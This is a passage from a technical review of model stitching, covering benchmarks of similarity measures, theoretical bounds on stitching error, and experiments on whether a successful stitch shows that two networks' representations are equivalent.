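*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and broader benchmark, compares 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check how well a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three compare groups of networks that should differ because of how they were trained, for example on correct or on random labels. The last checks whether layers of the same network get less similar as the distance between them grows. *From Layers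 to Networks* (2026), which tests new measures on this benchmark, describes the performance of similarity measures as "very task-dependent". But none of the six tests involves stitching, so a high score doesn't show that a measure can predict which stitches will work.

### Predicting stitched accuracy

Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, tested this prediction directly. They wanted to combine small and large vision transformers into hybrids whose computing needs fall in between. Three models from the Swin family allow 1,152 stitches, too many to train all of them, so a reliable index would save a lot of computation.

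For each stitch, they compared several scores with how much accuracy the fine-tuned hybrid lost relative to the intact top network. Their own score uses linear probes to turn each layer's features into class probabilities. It divides the difference in probabilities between the two layers at the join by the difference in probabilities between the top network's layer at the join and its next layer. A low score means the join requires little change compared with the change the next layer normally makes.

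| Score | Correlation with the accuracy drop | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-based score | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Probe-based score, shuffled labels | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CKA within each class, averaged | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Squared distance between features | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| CKA | 0.28 | 0.21 |

CKA was a weak predictor, seemingly because it lacks information about the task. It improved when it used the labels, and the probe-based score lost nearly all its predictive value when the probes were trained on shuffled labels.

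These numbers should be read with caution. CKA measures similarity, so a useful CKA score should correlate *negatively* with the accuracy drop. Sanyal and colleagues report a positive correlation without explaining why; they may have used 1 − CKA or left out the sign. They also considered only stitches between related models at matching stages, and CKA might be better at separating plausible stitches from hopeless ones than at ranking the plausible ones. And if fine-tuning changed the layers around the stitch, the final accuracy partly measures how well those layers adapted.

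An example from particle physics supports the same conclusion. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) stitches two transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. One of them receives a reduced description of each jet. When that transformer supplied the early layers, the stitched network's performance hardly changed with the depth of the cut, although CKA between the two transformers rose from 0.76 at the first cut to 0.93 at the last. By one standard measure, the stitched network stayed at about 99% of the performance of the transformer that supplied the later layers. By a stricter measure, the ability to reject background jets, it was less than half as good at every cut.

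### When does a close match guarantee a working stitch?

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that a good enough match between features does limit the stitching error. Let R be the average squared error of the intact top network's output, and let δ be the average squared error of the best linear map from the bottom network's features to the top network's. The result also needs a number κ, the Lipschitz constant of the later layers: if two sets of features are a distance t apart, the outputs are at most κt apart. The error of the best stitched network then satisfies

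R_stitch ≤ R + κ²δ + 2κ√(δR),

which is the same as

√R_stitch ≤ √R + κ√δ.

The proof has three steps. First, the stitched output's distance from the correct answer is at most the intact output's distance from it plus the distance between the two outputs. Second, the distance between the outputs is at most κ times the distance between the features. Third, the direct-matching map, whose average squared feature error is δ, is one of the available stitches, so the best stitch can't do worse than that map.

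Suppose R is 0.04 and δ is 0.01. If κ is 1, the bound is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If κ is 10, the bound is (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44, which is useless as a guarantee when the correct outputs are 0 and 1, because always answering 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25. The constant for a series of layers can be as large as the product of the constants for each layer, so the guarantee may be very weak when a deep network is cut at an early layer.

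A small δ guarantees a low stitching error if κ isn't too large, but a large δ doesn't rule out a low error. Insulla and colleagues conclude that alignment is a stronger kind of similarity than the kind measured by stitching.

They describe the result as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. But δ is the error left over from a linear regression, and CKA can be a poor guide to it. In the example with CKA of 0.78, a linear map recovers the original features exactly, so δ is 0 and a perfect stitch exists. In the opposite case, the top network has features 10a₁ and a₂, again with a₁ and a₂ uncorrelated and of equal variance, and the bottom network has only 10a₁. CKA is then 0.99995, and the bottom network's feature explains 99% of the variance in the top network's features, but no stitch can work if the top network's answer depends only on a₂.

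Almudévar and Ortega prove a related result without κ, but it requires the allowed maps to convert each representation into the other with no loss. They then tested imperfect conversions on the layers they had stitched in ordinary convolutional and fully connected networks. For each pair of layers, they measured how much of the variance in one layer's features a map from the other could explain, did the same in the opposite direction, and used the lower value as the score. As this score approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the intact network's accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also kept that much.

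## Does a successful stitch prove that two representations are equivalent?

A close enough match between two sets of features guarantees a working stitch, but researchers often reason the other way, from a working stitch to the conclusion that two representations are the same. A low error could support three different claims:

- Information: the bottom network's features contain what the task requires.
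- Compatibility: a simple map turns those features into something the top network can use.
- Reproduction: the map turns them into the top network's own features.

Task-loss matching directly tests compatibility by measuring how well the top network's later layers perform with the mapped features. Compatible features must also contain the information needed for the task, because the later layers receive nothing about a photograph except what passes through the bottom network. If the hybrid labels 90% of the test photographs correctly, the bottom network's features must be enough to label those 90%.

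A successful stitch doesn't prove that one network's features can be reproduced from the other's. In the earlier example of networks A and C, a stitch that turns C's only feature, c = a₁ − a₂, into (c, 0) lets A's later part give the right answer for every picture, but no map can recover a₁ and a₂ from c. Lenc and Vedaldi defined equivalence by reproduction, as φ′(x) ≈ Eφ(x) for every image x, so a stitch trained on the task doesn't test for equivalence as they defined it.

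Equivalence also requires maps in both directions, and each stitch tests only one direction. Even successful stitches in both directions wouldn't prove equivalence. Suppose network P computes a feature c and an unrelated feature u, network Q computes c and an unrelated feature v, and both use only c to classify. A stitch that copies c and sets the other feature to zero works in both directions, but no map can compute v from P's features or u from Q's.

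### Late layers in place of early ones

Hernandez and colleagues stitched every residual block of their small ResNets into every block of the others. A layer could replace almost any layer at an earlier relative depth, however distant, and the stitched network reached an accuracy near 90%. They had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitches between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 followed the same pattern.

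The 2018 experiments on an AlexNet-type network had produced a similar one-way pattern. Lenc and Vedaldi took it to mean that deep layers cover early ones, and suggested that the stitch undoes the layers in between. Hernandez and colleagues considered a related explanation, that networks keep most of an image's fine detail throughout, and two others. Late layers might keep little besides the class, so the stitch would only have to pass the class on. Or the stitch might produce unrealistic features that still lead to the right answer, which they call the "hacking" hypothesis.

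These last two explanations fit together. If a late layer has lost the fine detail, no map can rebuild an early layer's features from it, so a successful stitch must be supplying something other than those features. The 2018 results would then show compatibility but not covering, since Lenc and Vedaldi also defined covering by whether one representation can reproduce the other.

To test the hacking hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of stitches by direct matching and compared the outputs of both sets with the features the top network normally computes. They expected the task-trained stitches to be further from those features by many orders of magnitude. These stitches were usually further away, but in three of the four groups of results their average squared error was only about two to three times as large. In the fourth group, it was about a thousand times as large.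 They concluded that the test did not settle the question.

Two other results are evidence against the idea that late layers keep the detail in an easily recoverable form. The direct-matching stitches never reached high accuracy, even after 30 epochs of training instead of four. When Hernandez and colleagues trained stitches to turn each layer's features back into images, the images from deeper layers had less detail. Neither result is conclusive, because the detail could survive in a form that these stitches can't extract.

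Distance is a poor guide to accuracy and a poor test for hacking. It would be better to test whether the stitched features resemble any features the top network normally receives.

### When a layer is not its own best match

Balogh and Jelasity carried out such a test after finding that task-loss matching fails two basic checks. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10-type images, with different random starts. Within each network, they checked whether every layer was more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between networks, they repeated the corresponding-layer test that Kornblith and colleagues had used to compare similarity indices. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, which have 12.

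| Measure | ResNet-18: same layer, same network | Transformer: same layer, same network | ResNet-18: corresponding layer, other network | Transformer: corresponding layer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, stitched accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, numerical error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
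| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Training on the task must have caused the failures within a network, because every task-loss stitch started from the direct-matching solution, which passes that check perfectly. For a layer stitched to itself, this solution copies every channel.

These percentages exaggerate the problem in one respect. Many distant layers gave stitched accuracies as high as the correct layer did, so small differences could decide which layer ranked first. If several layers can replace a given layer equally well, no single layer is the most compatible. The low scores therefore show that stitched accuracy is a poor way to identify layers, but they don't show that the stitches failed.

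Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that task-loss matching produces out-of-distribution features, meaning features unlike those that the top network computes from ordinary images. To test this, they trained a separate detector network for each layer, in two stages. The detector first learned to classify images from the layer's normal features. It then learned to give a low "energy" to those features and a high energy to features of unrelated images. If the detector's ten class scores are s₁, …, s₁₀, the energy is

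−log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀)).

Energy is low when the detector is confident. One score of 25 and nine of 0 give an energy of about −25, while ten scores of 0 give −2.3. Training pushed the energy below −25 for normal features and above −7 for unrelated ones.

Balogh and Jelasity then measured how well the energy separated a stitch's output from the top network's own features, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. With task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1, although the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. Some layers stitched to themselves ended up with out-of-distribution features, even though their stitches had started as exact copies.

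Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet without pooling, so that all its layers had the same grid size. Task-loss matching still joined distant layers by producing out-of-distribution features, so differences in grid size don't explain the result.

The detector results are strong evidence that stitching does not reproduce the original features, since a detector could not tell exact copies from the originals. They are weaker evidence against compatibility, because a detector can also flag harmless changes. For example, the stitch that outputs (c, 0) always sets the second feature to zero, which A's early layers would rarely do.

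The results also apply only to the map that training found. Some stitches from a layer to itself produced out-of-distribution features, even though a layer is trivially equivalent to itself. So out-of-distribution features don't show that two representations are different, and a stitch's accuracy doesn't show that they are the same.

### The case for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it tests both whether the map can approximate the top network's own features and whether the later layers can work with the result. In their experiments, direct matching gave high accuracy only when the detector classified the features as normal. A success is therefore evidence that the map reproduces the top network's features, as well as that its output is compatible with the later layers.

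A failed stitch is harder to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* calls direct matching "overly penalizing" because it counts errors in directions that the later layers ignore. When direct matching was used to stitch different transformers, the stitched accuracy identified the corresponding layer only slightly more often than guessing. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and say it is unclear how far the problems with task-loss matching extend to other tasks and models.

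### Stitching networks that use different cues

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raise the separate objection that two networks can be stitched together even if they rely on different parts of the image. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different colour for each digit from 0 to 9, so a network could classify the images by either shape or colour.

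They trained ResNet-18s on altered versions of the images to control which cue each network used. One network learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape predicted the label. Another learned from plain patches of colour with no digit. They then stitched the colour network's early layers into the shape network, using the images where both cues predict the label. The hybrid was more accurate than the intact shape network at every cut.

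On these images, the colour features contain what the task requires, and the shape network's later layers can use them after an affine correction. So the information and compatibility claims are both true. But the result doesn't show whether the two networks detect the same things.

The colour network might have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues joined it to a network trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut, even though its later layers had learned only to recognise digits.

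They then removed the bottom network. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to each to make 6,000 examples per class. They could also stitch these "features" into a digit network. A similar experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet failed at the first two cuts, but it reached 96.59% accuracy at the third and 100% at later ones. The intact network's accuracy on real photographs is 76.13%.

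Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the features form well-separated clusters, one for each class. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around each random vector. Algebra supports this explanation at the last cut of a ResNet-18, where each image has 512 features. As long as none of the ten class averages is a weighted sum of the others, an affine map can send them to any ten points, including the top network's own class averages. At earlier cuts, the stitch must apply the same small matrix at every position, which is more restrictive.

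A stitch can even change which class a cluster represents. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially at later cuts. If the stitch had only aligned matching features, the network would still have classified the 7 as a 7.

This exposes a gap in the usual control, which uses an untrained bottom network. That network gives poor results at late cuts, which shows that the stitch can't separate the classes by itself. Insulla and colleagues likewise propose stitching from an untrained network to measure how much "unwanted learning" the stitch does. But an untrained network's late features aren't clustered by class, so this control can't show whether the stitch is only relabelling existing clusters.

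Most of these experiments train the stitch on a task that the top network never learned, which isn't normal practice. The main exception is the first experiment, where both colour and shape were available, and it casts the most doubt on ordinary uses of stitching. But its images were designed to contain a perfect shortcut, so it doesn't show how often networks trained on the same photographs rely on different cues.

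A test on more realistic images gave mixed results. Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, while networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, where local texture no longer predicts the class, must rely more on shape. Stitching the texture-based network into the shape-based one gave 61.53% accuracy at the third cut and 65.31% at the fourth, compared with 60.18% for the intact shape-based network on the same kind of images. The reverse stitch never exceeded 49.17%, but it used the stylized images, which may be harder to classify.

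Smith and colleagues also dispute that a hybrid's higher accuracy shows the bottom network has better features. The colour network's features improved the shape network, but at some cuts the reverse was also true, and they can't each be better than the other. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy. A fairer baseline is therefore a stitch between equally good networks. Bansal and colleagues used such a baseline when they compared features learned from different numbers of images, so this objection weakens that result less.

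### Do the networks ignore the same differences?

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* presents a stricter test in response to Smith and colleagues, which follows from the definition of covering. If φ′(x) = Eφ(x) for every image, then any two images with the same features under φ must also have the same features under φ′. So if φ represents two images identically and φ′ represents them differently, no map E of any kind can satisfy the equation.

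To find such pairs, the researchers take each training photograph and adjust the pixels of a random-noise image until the bottom network produces almost the same features for both. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, using the top network's own response to each one as the target, and test it on real photographs.

If the top network also responds to each artificial image as it does to the original, the targets barely change and the stitch should work. Otherwise, the targets are misleading and the stitch should fail on real photographs. Training on the correct labels avoids this problem because they don't come from the top network. Stitches trained that way still worked, so the artificial images had kept the information that the bottom network uses.

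The researchers stitched four ResNet-18s into one trained on CIFAR-10: the same network, one with a different random start, one trained mainly by SimCLR, and one trained on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The last network did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images, so it had learned very little about the objects in them. When the added pixels were present, however, it scored as highly similar to the top network in the deep layers under ordinary stitching. On the stricter test, its similarity soon fell to chance level. The other networks' scores fell more gradually, and they fell further the more the networks' training differed from the top network's.

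The added pixels also made direct matching misleading. In the deep layers, both networks' features mostly reflect the class, so a map between them can be fairly accurate on images where the pixel and the object agree. Two representations can therefore match closely on one set of images but not on another, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi's definition requires a match on every image.

The stricter test may be too strict for some purposes because it uses artificial images that start as noise. Two networks could respond differently to those images but match on every real photograph. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent measure of similarity to check their results against.

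### Was stitching meant to show equivalence?

The original papers only partly support the view that stitching was never more than a test of compatibility. Defenders of stitching can use that view to answer objections about unusual features and different cues.

In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether two representations "capture the same visual information". They defined two representations as equivalent if a map can reproduce one from the other. They noted that such a map would let the hybrid network perform as well as the original, and inferred that they could learn the map by minimising the classification loss. This reasoning shows that reproduction leads to good performance, but their conclusion that interchangeable layers are equivalent requires that good performance also implies reproduction.

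Bansal and colleagues defined the method more carefully in 2021. They wrote that stitching shows whether a linear map can turn one representation into the other, but "only in the subspace that is relevant" to achieving a low loss. This allows for differences that the top network does not use, but the claim is still slightly too strong.

Suppose a bottom network computes only d = (a₁ − a₂ − 1.5)³. This is positive exactly when a₁ − a₂ exceeds 1.5, network A's threshold for "cat", so a stitch that outputs (d + 1.5, 0) gives A's answer for every picture. But as a₁ − a₂ goes from 1 to 2 to 3, d goes from −0.125 to 0.125 to 3.375. Equal steps in a₁ − a₂ give unequal steps in d, so no affine map can recover a₁ − a₂ from d, even though a₁ − a₂ is the only quantity A uses.

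Elsewhere, Bansal and colleagues claim much more than compatibility. They write that networks that can be stitched at every layer have "essentially equivalent internal representations", and that networks with very different representations would fail this test. The colour and shape networks are a counterexample, at least on images where both cues predict the label. The reply is a better defence of Csiszárik and colleagues, who distinguished functional from representational similarity from the start.
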